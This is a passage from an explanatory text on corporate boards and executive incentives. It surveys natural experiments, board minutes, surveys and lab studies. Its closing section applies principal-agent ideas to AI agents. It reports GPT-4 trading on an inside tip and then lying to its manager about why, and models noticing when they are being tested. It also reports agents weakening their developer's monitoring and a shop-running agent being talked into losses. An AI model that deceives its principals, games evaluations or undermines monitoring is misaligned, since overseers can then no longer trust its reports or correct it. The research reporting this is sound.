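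The draft also found that companies whose information was hard to obtain tended to have fewer outside directors to begin with. This pattern could appear whether boards were well or badly chosen. A chief executive might always want fewer outside directors than shareholders do, but also own some shares and so not want the company to fail. That executive would accept more outsiders as information became easier to obtain, but still too few. Only an outside change could therefore distinguish well-chosen boards from badly chosen ones.

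Duchin and colleagues treated the new rules as an outside source of change in boards, using each company's failure to comply with them as an instrument. They used it to predict how much the company's board would change, then tested whether the predicted change was related to performance. This method works only if non-compliance predicts the change in the board and affects performance in no other way.

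Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, re-examined the study and found that it failed the first condition. Companies that did not comply had far fewer outside directors than those that did, so the two groups were not comparable. Once Atanasov and Black restricted the comparison to similar companies, non-compliance no longer predicted a significant change in the board. The two groups had also followed different trends before the rules. A company with few outside directors has more room to add some, and might have done so without any rule.

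Masulis adds that the study did not separate the effect of having more outside directors from that of having an independent audit committee. Outside directors plausibly do better where information is easy to get, but this study is weak evidence for that. *The Trouble with Instruments* finds similar problems in other papers that use the same rules, so the effect of the listing rules on company performance is still largely unknown.

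### Share prices after a director's sudden death

A director's sudden death also changes a board for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. If investors think the director was valuable, the share price should fall when they hear the news.

Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, studied sudden deaths of American directors between 1994 and 2007. The sample included 229 directors, 108 of them independent, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011). Share prices fell by 0.85% on average after an independent director died. For the average company, worth $4 billion, this was a loss of about $35 million.

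Most deaths are not sudden, and investors may already have allowed for a death that follows a long illness. In a 2008 draft, Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen found 698 directors who had died and kept 270 whose deaths appeared to be unexpected, mainly from heart attacks, strokes and accidents. They excluded deaths from cancer or complications after surgery, and any death for which news reports gave conflicting causes. For a third of the 270, however, the reports described the death only as sudden, so some investors may have known that the director was ill.

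The reaction depended on how independent the director really was. It was 1.8 percentage points less negative if the current chief executive had appointed the director. That is more than the average fall, which suggests that investors saw little value in the independence of such directors. Each additional year on the board made the reaction 0.16 points less negative. The reaction was more negative if the director had chaired the board, sat on the audit committee or held the deciding vote between insiders and outsiders. These results and the findings on co-opted directors are good evidence that formal independence is a poor guide to actual independence.

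When a director dies, the company loses their skills and contacts as well as their independence. Nguyen and Nielsen tried to isolate the effect of independence by studying people who were independent directors at one company and insiders or affiliates at another. Because both companies lost the same person, ability should not explain a difference in how their share prices reacted. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Firm Board Outsiders* reports that this method gave a fall of about 5%, but from only 30 directors. At a company worth $4 billion, a 5% fall would mean that one part-time director's independence was worth $200 million, which is hard to believe.

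Directors' contacts seem to matter. *Powerful Independent Directors* (Fogel, Ma and Morck, 2014) found that share prices fell significantly after an independent director's death only if the director had held a strong position in business networks. Such directors may be more willing to challenge an executive because other companies would offer them a board seat, or they may be more useful to the company in other ways.

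Masulis describes a 2014 study by Antonio Falato, Dalida Kadyrzhanova and Ugur Lel of directors who sat on two boards. When an executive or fellow director died at one company, the surviving director had more work there and less time for the other company. The other company's share price fell, its accounts became less reliable and its executives took more private benefits. That company had lost only some of the director's attention, so this is better evidence that monitoring itself is valuable than studies of companies where a director died.

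None of these studies shows that forcing companies to appoint more independent directors would raise the companies' value. Losing a director the company chose is different from having to appoint one it did not want. Tangaa Nielsen (2021), in *Essays on the Value of CEOs and Directors*, extended the study of sudden deaths to other countries and found that independent directors were worth more to shareholders when companies had appointed them voluntarily than when a law required their appointment or a code recommended it.

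### Option grants and risk

Options reward risk-taking, but they also tie more of the executive's wealth to the company, which could make a cautious executive take less risk. Comparing companies does not show which effect is stronger, since boards may grant more options when they want the executive to take risks.

Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, used the pay plans of large American companies as a natural experiment. Many boards set option grants for several years at a time. Some plans keep the value of each year's grant the same until the plan ends, and the value usually jumps when a new plan begins. The date of the jump depends on a schedule the board set years earlier.

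Other plans fix the number of options. Suppose an executive receives 100,000 options a year, each worth 40% of the share price. If the price is $50, the grant is worth $2 million. If a boom in the industry raises the price to $60, the next grant is worth $2.4 million without any new decision by the board. An executive whose plan fixes the value would still get $2 million.

Both methods gave similar results. A 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by between 2.8% and 4.2%. Much of this increase came from borrowing, which magnifies shareholders' gains and losses. If a company has assets worth $100 million and debts of $20 million, a 10% fall in its assets reduces the shareholders' stake by 12.5%. With debts of $40 million, the same fall reduces it by 16.7%.

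Each method could be misleading by itself. A new pay plan may begin at the same time as a new strategy, and companies that fix the number of options they grant may respond differently to a boom for other reasons. Two such different problems are less likely to produce nearly the same estimate, so the agreement is fairly strong evidence that options increase risk-taking at the levels boards were granting.

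Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, studied a change in accounting and reached a different conclusion. In the mid-2000s a new standard, FAS 123R, made American companies deduct the estimated value of options from profits. It did not change what options cost shareholders or how they affected executives' incentives.

Companies nevertheless cut their use of options sharply, and those whose reported profits would have fallen the most made larger cuts. This suggests that many boards had been granting options because they looked free, as Murphy suspected. Hayes and colleagues found little evidence that companies then chose safer investments or borrowed less, as we would expect if options had been encouraging risk.

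The accounting study has a weaker comparison group because the standard applied to every company at about the same time, and companies differed only in how much it affected their profits. Executives also kept the options they already had, and boards often granted shares that vested only if the company met a target instead of new options. These shares can reward risk in a similar way, so incentives to take risks may have fallen less than the number of options did. Shue and Townsend's estimate is the better guide to the effect of an additional grant, though the accounting change is more useful for explaining why boards granted so many options.

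### Vesting shares and investment cuts

An executive who is about to sell shares has a reason to raise this quarter's profits at the expense of later ones. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, tested whether executives do this, using quarterly records of American companies from 2006 to 2010. They measured how much of the chief executive's stock and options would vest in each quarter. The board had usually set the vesting dates several years earlier, when it could not have known what investment opportunities the company would have that quarter.

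In quarters when more of the executive's shares and options vested, spending on research and equipment grew more slowly and companies were more likely to issue favourable profit forecasts. Executives tend to sell soon after vesting, so both patterns are consistent with executives trying to support the share price while they sell.

The vesting schedule is not completely random. A board may have set it to match the expected end of a large project, when investment would fall anyway, and if shares vest on meeting a profit target, the investment cuts can cause the vesting rather than the other way round. Some of the cuts may also have been good for shareholders, if they ended wasteful projects. But the good news in the same quarters makes it less likely that companies were cutting investment because their prospects had worsened. The study therefore supports Holmström's case for long vesting, but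 if a large block of shares vests on a single date, a long wait only postpones the temptation to cut investment. Spreading the vesting over several years would reduce that temptation at any one time.

### Close shareholder votes

Since 2011, American law has required most listed companies to hold a regular shareholder vote on executives' pay, known as say on pay. The vote is advisory, so the board can ignore it. Before that, shareholders at some companies proposed such votes, and other shareholders voted on the proposals.

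Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe (2016), in *Say Pays!*, used a regression discontinuity design. They compared companies where shareholder proposals for a vote on executive pay narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. Companies where 80% of shareholders support such a proposal probably differ in many ways from those where 20% do, but whether a proposal gets 49% or 51% may be largely chance. If so, a difference between companies just above and just below the 50% line is likely to come from the proposal passing.

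Cuñat and colleagues studied votes at large and medium-sized American companies from 2006 to 2010. They estimated that adopting say on pay raised a company's market value by about 5% and later improved its profitability, but had little effect on the level or structure of executives' pay. They suggest that the vote works as a regular vote of confidence in the chief executive, which encourages better overall performance.

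Lower pay could not have produced a 5% gain. The median chief executive of an S&P 500 company earns about 0.03% of the company's value a year, so even if the executive worked for nothing, shareholders would need more than 150 years to save that much. The whole gain would have to come from better management, which is a lot to expect from an advisory vote. Few proposals receive close to 50% of the vote, so the estimate is imprecise and the true effect may be much smaller.

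The results of close votes are also probably not random. Bach and Metzger (2019), in *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?*, found that management wins far more of the close votes on shareholder proposals than it loses. Managers can see early results and lobby large shareholders before the vote closes. Companies where a proposal narrowly failed may therefore have more determined or better-connected managers than those where it narrowly passed, and that difference could affect their value too. Even if the estimate is right, it applies to companies whose shareholders were almost evenly divided, and may not apply to the thousands of companies that have had to hold the vote since 2011.

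Shareholders can also put pressure on a board by voting against its members. Under the traditional American rule, a candidate with no opponent can win with a single vote, however many shareholders withhold theirs. Several states have passed laws supporting majority voting, under which a candidate needs more votes for than against. *Majority Voting Legislation and CEO Incentive Compensation* (2025) uses the fact that states passed these laws at different times as a natural experiment. After a state passed such a law, chief executives received less incentive pay, especially at companies with few independent directors. Boards also had fewer co-opted members and fewer directors who sat on several other boards.

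The cut in incentive pay did not significantly change companies' policies, volatility or profits. *Majority Voting Legislation and CEO Incentive Compensation* interprets this as a sign that monitoring can replace incentive pay, so executives who faced a stricter board needed less of it. The linear contract implies the opposite, because better monitoring makes it worthwhile to give the executive a larger share of output. But the results would look the same if the incentive pay had never achieved much and a stronger board had stopped wasting money on it. States may also have passed these laws alongside other changes to company law, and companies can choose where to incorporate, so the laws may not be the only difference between the two groups.

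## Minutes, votes and surveys from inside boards

Natural experiments can show what happens after a board changes, but to learn what directors say to the chief executive and why they vote as they do, researchers have to ask the directors or read the board's own records.

### Early accounts of passive boards

Myles Mace, who interviewed executives and directors, concluded in 1971 that boards gave advice, imposed some discipline and acted in a crisis, for example when the company needed a new chief executive. According to Adams and colleagues, Mace thought the discipline came largely from managers knowing they would have to appear before a group of their peers from time to time. Directors advised mostly by listening while the chief executive tried out ideas. In 1989 Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver described boards as so passive that they provided little discipline.

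In a survey that Demb and Neubauer published in 1992, 75% of directors said they set the company's strategy and overall direction. Only 45% said they oversaw top management, 26% mentioned hiring and dismissing executives, and 23% saw themselves as watchdogs for shareholders. Most of these directors were European, and about 4% were American. The answers may reflect how directors like to see themselves, since setting strategy sounds more flattering than checking someone else's work.

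Boards may have become less passive since then. MacAvoy and Millstein argued in 1999 that they had, and found that companies were more profitable if CalPERS, a Californian pension fund, gave their board procedures a high grade. But profitable companies may find it easier to adopt good procedures. The rise in dismissals described earlier is better evidence that boards have become less passive.

### A year of minutes

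Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, studied complete minutes from eleven Israeli companies that the government owned wholly or in part. The minutes cover a year at each company, with 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings in total, and record what each person said.

Schwartz-Ziv split the 4,758 pages into 2,459 items, of which 1,422 ended in a decision. The coding shows whether the board asked for more information on each item, and whether it changed the proposal or worked out its own policy. For decisions, it also shows whether the directors voted unanimously and whether they followed the chief executive's proposal.

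| Subject | Share of all items | Items on which the board asked for more information | Decisions at least partly against the chief executive's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and contracts | 28% | 18% | 2.0% |
| Business issues | 24% | 11% | 1.0% |
| Staff and benefits | 19% | 9% | 4.5% |
| Financial issues | 15% | 13% | 4.5% |
| Formalities | 15% | 0% | 0.6% |
| All subjects | 100% | 11% | 2.5% |

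Boards opposed the chief executive in only 2.5% of decisions, and in 1% of those on business issues. In 99% of decisions they had only one proposal to consider. But they changed a proposal or developed their own on about 9% of items. In 63% of meetings they changed or developed a proposal, asked for more information, or opposed the chief executive at least once.

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach classified the items by subject and counted about two-thirds as supervisory. Some of their choices are odd. They counted approving the minutes of the last meeting as supervision but hiring or dismissing an executive as management, even though hiring and dismissal are the main purpose of monitoring in many of the models described earlier. If we leave out the formalities and count hiring and dismissal as supervision, the share is still about two-thirds.

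Only about 1% of items concerned strategy, although three-quarters of the directors in Demb and Neubauer's study said they set strategy. This count may understate the board's role, because one discussion of strategy can matter more than fifty contracts. But when one of the companies had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new partner and then told the board. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

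Boards were most active in choosing executives, taking some initiative on 25 of the 68 items about appointing or dismissing them. Four of the eleven companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive during the year, and at least two of these departures looked voluntary but were not. In one case, a young chief executive was good at launching projects but bad at running daily operations, and stopped reporting the operating figures to the board as they got worse. Several directors made it clear that the board wanted someone else. The executive found a good job elsewhere and the company announced the move with thanks, so Parrino's method would count the departure as voluntary.

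These boards are unusual because government ministers appoint the directors, who earn between $185 and $350 a meeting, and in practice their reappointment does not depend on how well they or the company perform. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect that directors with more money at stake would be more active. Minutes also have limits as evidence. At many companies they are short, edited summaries, and directors may choose their words carefully because a court could read them. The Israeli minutes were unusually full and uncensored, but they still leave out conversations before and after the meeting.

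### Votes against management in China

In 2004 China's securities regulator began requiring listed companies to disclose how their independent directors voted. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected all 859 proposals up to 2012 on which at least one independent director abstained or voted against. They estimate that such dissent occurred at about 0.6% of board meetings. The most common subjects were investments and restructuring, followed by deals with related parties, such as a company that the controlling shareholder also owns.

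Comparing companies could mislead, since a company with strict directors may avoid making bad proposals, so Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted differently on the same proposal. On average, 34% of the independent directors voting on proposals that split the board this way dissented. A director who was ten years older than a colleague was about 3 percentage points less likely to dissent. Directors who appeared more often in the press or sat on more boards were more likely to dissent. Lawyers dissented most and the heads of other companies least. Directors with social ties to the company's leaders, such as having attended the same university, were more lenient.

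Independent directors in China can serve two three-year terms at a company. Those in their first term, who still needed management's support for a second, were about 5 percentage points less likely to dissent than colleagues in their last term. Companies reappointed 45% of dissenters, compared with 56% of other directors, and dissenters were also more likely to leave before their term ended.

However, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies over the next three years than colleagues on the same board who had not dissented. That is about one extra seat for every seven dissenters, a modest reward given the risk to their existing seats. Only less well-known dissenters gained significantly more seats, so this reward does not explain why the best-known directors dissented most. They may have done so because the risk was lower for them, since only younger and less well-known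 dissenters were significantly more likely to lose their seats early.

*Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* reports that vigilant Chinese directors tended to lose board seats and gained nothing from their reputation in the long run, possibly because many companies prefer lax directors.

Fear of punishment may be a stronger motive. When regulators punished a company, they also punished 44% of its independent directors, but Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissenting cut a director's risk of punishment to about 31%. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* reports that directors became more likely to vote against management after a regulator penalised someone in their network for negligence. Directors of Delaware companies have less reason to fear punishment, because courts there rarely hold them liable for poor monitoring.

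Dissent seldom stopped a proposal (92% of the disputed ones passed), but outsiders took it as a warning. Share prices fell by about 2% to 2.6% around the announcement, banks lent less to the company over the next year, and the regulator almost always opened an investigation. A Chinese director who votes no is therefore warning the public, which is a much bigger step than voting no in a private meeting.

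### Why directors rarely vote no

Directors may rarely dissent because they are captured, serving the chief executive instead of the shareholders, or because the two sides settle their differences before the vote. The Israeli minutes contain examples of both. At two companies, the directors thought the chief executive's proposed budget was much too high. One board demanded a new budget with large cuts. At the other company, the chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved the budget. A voting record would show opposition only at the first company.

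Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that directors often disagreed during discussion, but that in many cases the minority then voted with the majority. This finding and the caution of first-term directors in China both fit Warther's model, in which directors stay silent for fear of losing their seats. The chief executive attended nearly every meeting at the Israeli companies Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied, which may have made it harder to object.

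But there is also evidence that management considers the board's views when making proposals. In China, first-term directors dissented less than other directors voting on the same proposal, but this difference disappeared when Jiang and colleagues compared different boards. They suggest that management brings fewer bad proposals to directors who are ready to oppose them. Such directors may therefore protect shareholders even if they never dissent.

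The number of dissenting votes is therefore a poor measure of how well a board monitors, and the questions directors ask are a better one. Two of the Israeli companies asked their boards to approve expensive early-retirement plans. One board accepted a total cost without learning what it included. The other had detailed figures but also asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire to replace them, and it waited until the next meeting for the answers. Both boards approved their plans. Even full minutes can omit an agreement that directors reached privately, but sworn testimony, such as that of Tesla's directors, can sometimes reveal it.

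### What private equity boards know

Private equity funds buy large stakes in companies, usually take seats on the board, and aim to sell at a profit within several years. They have much more reason to monitor the chief executive than a director who owns a tiny fraction of the shares. Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist (2012), in *Monitoring Managers*, studied 473 companies that 43 such funds had invested in across formerly communist countries. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which had invested in the funds, reviewed each company twice a year. Its confidential reports recorded what the directors thought of the chief executive and whether an executive who left had been forced out.

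Cornelli and colleagues distinguish between hard information, such as whether the company met its budget, and soft information, such as the directors' opinion of the chief executive's competence. The average dismissal rate was about 7%. If the directors considered an executive incompetent, the chance of dismissal in the following year rose by 31 percentage points. A one-step fall in results on a five-step scale, such as from meeting the budget to missing it, raised the chance by 8.5 points.

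Financial results were often a poor guide to what directors thought of the chief executive. In 46% of cases in which a board first called its chief executive incompetent, the company had met or beaten its budget the year before. In 89% of cases in which a company missed its budget, the board did not go on to judge the executive incompetent. Boards did not dismiss executives for bad luck, or for decisions that turned out badly but had been reasonable. They were more careful than the boards of listed American companies studied by Jenter and Kanaan, where executives were more likely to lose their jobs in an industry slump.

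An opinion that leads to a dismissal could still be wrong, or directors could have invented it to justify a decision they had already made. A change in the law helps to test whether they invented it. At first, only a shareholders' meeting could dismiss a chief executive in these 19 countries, but 13 of them later gave boards that power. Directors complained of incompetence about as often before the change as after it, so they were probably not just making excuses. Companies dismissed about 3% of chief executives a year in the five years before the change, 13% in the year of the change, and an average of 9% a year afterwards.

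After the change, the directors' opinion of the executive had more than twice as much effect on dismissals as before, while the effect of missing the budget stayed the same. This makes sense because a director can show the accounts to a shareholders' meeting but may struggle to prove to shareholders that an executive lacks leadership, whereas fellow directors have seen the executive at work.

Cornelli and colleagues also used the new laws as a natural experiment to test whether dismissals helped. Using only the dismissals that the laws made possible, they estimate that replacing the executive nearly doubled the chance of success on one measure, based on whether the fund sold the company or listed it on a stock exchange. A simple comparison suggests that dismissals did not help, because boards dismiss executives at companies that are already in trouble. Their estimate assumes that the laws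 affected performance only through dismissals. Executives might also have worked harder once the board could remove them, though Cornelli and colleagues present evidence against this.

Better information can also make a board more patient. In *CEO Turnover in LBOs*, Cornelli and Karakaş studied leveraged buyouts, in which a private equity fund buys a company largely with borrowed money. After the buyout, annual chief executive turnover fell from 14.5% to 9.2% and depended less on recent results. Where the funds were more involved in the board, fewer chief executives left and operating performance improved. A low dismissal rate may therefore be a sign of a well-informed board rather than a weak one.

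In the reports, boards complained of executives shirking, self-dealing, empire-building or seeking an easy life at only about 27 of the 473 companies, and these complaints did not significantly raise the chance of dismissal. Private equity funds usually give executives large stakes, which may have prevented some of this behaviour. Listed companies with no large shareholder have less protection against such behaviour, and their directors may also know less about the executive.

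### What directors and investors say pay is for

Edmans, Gosling and Jenter (2023) surveyed 203 non-executive directors of listed British companies and 159 institutional investors in late 2020 for *CEO compensation*. They asked both groups to rank three goals in setting a chief executive's pay.

| Most important goal | Directors | Investors |
|---|---|---|
| Attracting or keeping the right chief executive | 65% | 44% |
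| Motivating the chief executive | 34% | 51% |
| Keeping pay down | 1% | 5% |

Directors worry more about losing a good executive, while investors worry more about incentives. Seventy-eight percent of investors thought executives would make better decisions if their incentives were longer-term, but only 21% of directors agreed. The theory of vesting supports the investors' view, although directors may know more about what a candidate will accept.

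Two-thirds of the directors would give up some shareholder value to avoid controversy over pay, and investors were the group they least wanted to upset. This is strange if investors want shareholder value too. The directors seem to believe that investors' rules on pay make companies worse off, and 77% said these rules had forced them to pay less than they wanted. Investors may misunderstand the market for executives, or directors may overestimate what their own executive is worth.

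The directors' answers give some support to both explanations. Of those who had been forced to pay less, 42% said the lower pay made the executive less motivated, but 41% said it had done no harm. The second answer is more convincing, because the directors who gave it were admitting that they had wanted to pay more than they needed to. Only 7% said the executive had left.

Directors' and investors' views differed from much of the standard theory of incentive pay. When deciding how much pay should vary with results, they gave little weight to the riskiness of the business or the executive's dislike of risk, both central to the linear contract. They thought executives worked hard mainly out of personal motivation and concern for their reputation, and less for money. Fewer than 20% of directors thought the risk of dismissal or the prospect of a job at a larger company was an important motive,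 although models of career concerns depend on such motives.

Directors and investors considered variable pay important, partly because, they said, executives see a reward for good results as fair recognition, even if they don't need the money. The models leave out this reason. Many directors also thought it fair for a chief executive to benefit from luck, such as an industry boom, because shareholders do, whereas the informativeness principle generally implies that boards should exclude the boom's effect from pay.

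Fairness is a convenient explanation for directors who have approved generous pay. Only 15.5% of the directors Edmans and colleagues contacted replied, and the researchers asked directors and investors, but not chief executives, what motivates chief executives. Boards may also follow the theory without thinking in its terms. For example, if cautious candidates keep turning down contracts with large bonuses, a board may offer a higher salary instead, even if no director has considered risk aversion.

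## Controlled experiments with people and with AI systems

If executives work hard mainly out of personal motivation, as British directors told Edmans and colleagues, tight control by the board could do harm, because executives may resent it and do less. Researchers can hardly test this with company records, since boards probably keep the tightest control over executives they already distrust. In a laboratory, researchers can decide who faces control and keep everything else the same.

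### When control backfires

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld report an experiment with students in Zurich. They paired each principal with an anonymous agent. The agent started with 120 points, which were worth money, and the principal started with none. The agent chose how many points to give up, and the experimenters doubled them for the principal. The points given up stand for effort, which benefits the principal more than it burdens the agent.

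Before the agent decided, the principal could leave the choice free or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the group. Agents said in advance what they would give in each case, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare how the same person responded to control and to trust. A purely selfish agent gives nothing when the choice is free and exactly the minimum when there is one, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose one. The table gives rounded averages.

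| Minimum | Points given if free | Points given if controlled | Principal receives if agent is free | Principal receives if agent is controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 12 | 50 | 24 |
| 10 | 23 | 18 | 46 | 35 |
| 20 | 27 | 25 | 53 | 51 |

Imposing a minimum of 5 halved what the principal received. Imposing a minimum of 20 made little difference, because the extra that selfish agents had to give made up for what the others held back. Most of the agents who gave less under control said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Agents gave considerably more when the rules of the game set the minimum than when the principal chose to impose it, so they were reacting mostly to the principal's decision and not to the limit itself.

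Whether control benefits the principal depends on how many agents are selfish. Suppose a required minimum of 10 points makes selfish agents give 10 instead of none, and makes generous agents give 20 instead of 30. The principal then gains from control if more than half of the agents are selfish, and loses if fewer than half are.

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment with the two lower minimums on four groups, 476 people in all. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Agents again held back when principals controlled them, but usually not by enough to cancel the direct benefit of the minimum. Schnedler and Vadovic (2011) found that control did less damage if it protected something the principal already owned, or if it was not aimed at a particular agent. An annual audit or an expenses rule for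 all staff should therefore offend a chief executive less than a special investigation.

The minimum in these games is a rule, and the principal learns nothing from it, so the experiments provide little evidence about monitoring as a way of gathering information. A chief executive also knows before taking the job that the board has a legal duty to supervise. But the students' behavior gives boards a reason for restraint that differs from Adams and Ferreira's. In that theory, an executive withholds information because a better-informed board would monitor more closely and might take over decisions. The agents in this game had no information to withhold and were reacting to the principal's distrust.

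### Very large rewards

The linear contract assumes that more effort produces more output. Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009) questioned this in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*. People who badly want to succeed may become self-conscious, or concentrate so narrowly that they miss an unusual solution.

Ariely and colleagues ran their experiment in a rural town in India, where a research budget could cover rewards that were very large by local standards. They randomly assigned 87 residents to small, medium or large rewards for six games, such as repeating a sequence of lights or fitting metal pieces into a frame. A "very good" score earned the full reward and a "good" score earned half. The largest reward for one game, 400 rupees, was close to what an average person in rural India spent in a month.

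| Maximum reward per game | Share of possible earnings that players won | Share of games with a "very good" score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rupees | 35% | 26% |
| 40 rupees | 37% | 22% |
| 400 rupees | 20% | 6% |

Raising the reward tenfold from small to medium made no significant difference to performance, but raising it tenfold again made people perform much worse. Nobody offered the largest reward solved the metal puzzle quickly enough for a "very good" score, while a quarter of those offered the smallest did. Every game except throwing balls at a target followed this general pattern, though the drop was not statistically clear in all of them.

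A second experiment helps to separate effort from skill. Ariely and colleagues gave 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology two tasks, each with a maximum reward of $30 in one round and $300 in another. In one task, the students alternated between two keys as fast as they could for four minutes. In the other, they searched grids of twelve numbers for the two that added up to 10. The larger reward evidently made them try harder, since their key-pressing improved, but it made them worse at the adding task, which required thought.

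Other evidence suggests that large rewards are more often useless than harmful. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on four common reasoning errors, such as relying too much on an arbitrary starting number. Very high rewards made the students take 40% longer to answer, but their answers were only slightly better or no better.

A chief executive's work is much more like the adding task than like pressing keys. But executives usually have weeks and a staff of advisers for a major decision, and someone who already owns $67 million of shares is probably less nervous about a bonus than a villager who could win several months' spending money. The Indian result is a better argument against a huge payment that depends on a single event, such as completing a takeover, than against shares that vest over years.

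### A boardroom in a classroom

In *Corporate board composition, protocols, and voting behavior*, Gillette, Noe and Rebello (2003) tested whether outside directors can prevent bad decisions even though they know less than the managers. Finance students played the directors on boards that usually had three informed insiders and four uninformed outsiders, whom the researchers called watchdogs.

In each round the board voted on a project that was equally likely to be good or bad. Only the insiders knew which. They earned at least 90 cents if the board accepted the project, good or bad, and at most 60 cents if it did not. Each watchdog earned 70 cents if the board accepted a good project, nothing if it accepted a bad one, and 50 cents if it rejected the project. All seven members could talk before they voted. The four watchdogs could vote no or abstain, and because they outnumbered the three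 insiders, they could always block a project.

If the insiders tell the truth and the watchdogs believe them, a watchdog earns an average of 60 cents a round. A watchdog would earn 35 cents if the board accepted every project and 50 cents if it rejected every project. Insiders also earn more when they are honest and believed than when the board rejects every project, but whenever a project is bad, they would gain by lying together. Watchdogs who expect this should reject every project, which leaves everyone worse off than if the insiders were honest and believed.

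Boards made up entirely of insiders never rejected a bad project. When boards included watchdogs and changed members after every round, insiders always told the truth and the board always made the right decision. The watchdogs had no information of their own, but their power to block projects made lying a poor long-term strategy for the insiders.

Boards whose members stayed together did worse. In four of five such sessions, the insiders tried to deceive the watchdogs the first time a project was bad. In the version where insiders risked a fine for voting differently from each other, these boards rejected 19 of 20 bad projects but accepted only 6 of 10 good ones. Three of the four mistaken rejections came from a single group, so the acceptance rate for good projects is imprecise. When watchdogs refused every project, it was usually soon after insiders had tricked them. These sessions are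 the more relevant comparison because members of real boards also stay together for years.

The fine for disagreement had no clear effect on anyone's votes. It resembles the risk a dissenting director takes in Warther's model, but it was only 35 cents, with a 20% chance of having to pay. A director who might lose a seat worth $200,000 has more reason to keep quiet.

Gillette, Noe and Rebello, in *Board structures around the world*, later ran experiments comparing several types of board. Two-tier boards were good at stopping bad projects but often rejected good ones too. This fits Adams and Ferreira's theory, in which separate supervisors lack the executive's information. Insider-controlled boards frequently did what was best for the institution even when it was not best for the insiders, so self-interest alone does not predict how board members will vote.

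### How far students resemble directors

Students in these experiments played for less than a dollar a round, so they may not behave like directors responsible for billions. The size of the sums may not matter much, though. A director who owns 0.1% of a company also has little money at stake in most votes, and in an experiment in Nairobi, very high rewards hardly changed how well people reasoned.

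Other differences are more serious. The student watchdogs knew exactly what the insiders wanted and learned after each vote whether the project had been good. Directors may wait five years to learn whether an acquisition was a mistake, and the chief executive can still blame the economy. The watchdogs also wanted what was best for the institution because the researchers paid them for it, whereas real outside directors may want to please the executive who helped them get the seat. The experiment shows that loyal outsiders with enough votes can restrain better-informed insiders, but not that a company can find such outsiders by requiring formal independence.

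Students also have no experience of running a company, no reputation among other boards and no legal duties. Random assignment makes it fairly certain that control or a large reward caused the change in their behaviour, but it gives little idea of how large the change would be in a boardroom.

### AI agents with conflicting instructions

Researchers can put an AI agent in the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail, which no board can do with a chief executive. Interpreting the failures is harder, because an agent may be pursuing the wrong goal or, as Kolt pointed out, may lack competence.

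In an early experiment on goals, reported in *Of Models and Tin Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) told two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to act as a shopping assistant that would serve the customer's best interests but also represent a company. In one scenario the company was the oil firm Shell, and the instructions described the assistant as deeply committed to Shell's profits and to fossil fuels. The customer had $50,000 and strongly preferred an electric car. The shop offered a Tesla for $40,000 and a Porsche Cayenne for $50,000.

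In 480 trials of this scenario, Phelps and Ranson also varied whether the customer, the company, both or neither would read the assistant's explanation of its choice. The assistant sometimes bought the Porsche, depending on the model and on who would see the explanation. GPT-3.5 responded more than GPT-4 to changes in who was informed. In another scenario, with OpenAI as the company, a customer preferred a Nazi propaganda film to a romantic comedy, and the assistant consistently chose the comedy.

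The researchers wrote a conflict into the Shell assistant's instructions by giving it two principals who wanted different things. The assistant was more like a director who also works for one of the company's suppliers than an executive who shirks. The film scenario illustrates that principals sometimes should not get what they ask for. Phelps and Ranson suggested that outside incentives, like a salesperson's bonus, might influence language models, but they did not test this.

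Later experiments, several of which *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* cites, found that AI agents can act against their principals' wishes without being instructed to. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated company whose managers disapproved of insider trading. When the company was struggling and the model received an inside tip, it often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. It did so less often when the researchers removed the pressure to get results. Pressure can therefore lead an AI agent to misbehave even though it has no bonus to gain, much as sales targets led employees to misbehave at Wells Fargo.

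Training can reduce such behaviour. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that training one model not to break rules secretly cut this behaviour from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to notice that it was being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary work. In October 2026 ABC News reported that OpenAI had found some of its agents weakening the company's monitoring of them. The robot in the off-switch game would have no reason to do this if it was unsure what its principal wanted and trusted the principal's judgement.

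### An AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in which an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop with real goods and customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the trial with Andon Labs. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the agent's instructions to generate profits and the warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic let it keep notes because the shop's full history would have been too long for the model to process at once.

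Claudius, the AI agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, lost money. Staff talked it into giving discounts, giving away goods, and selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Its instructions told it to make a profit, as an owner would want, so stating the goal was clearly not enough.

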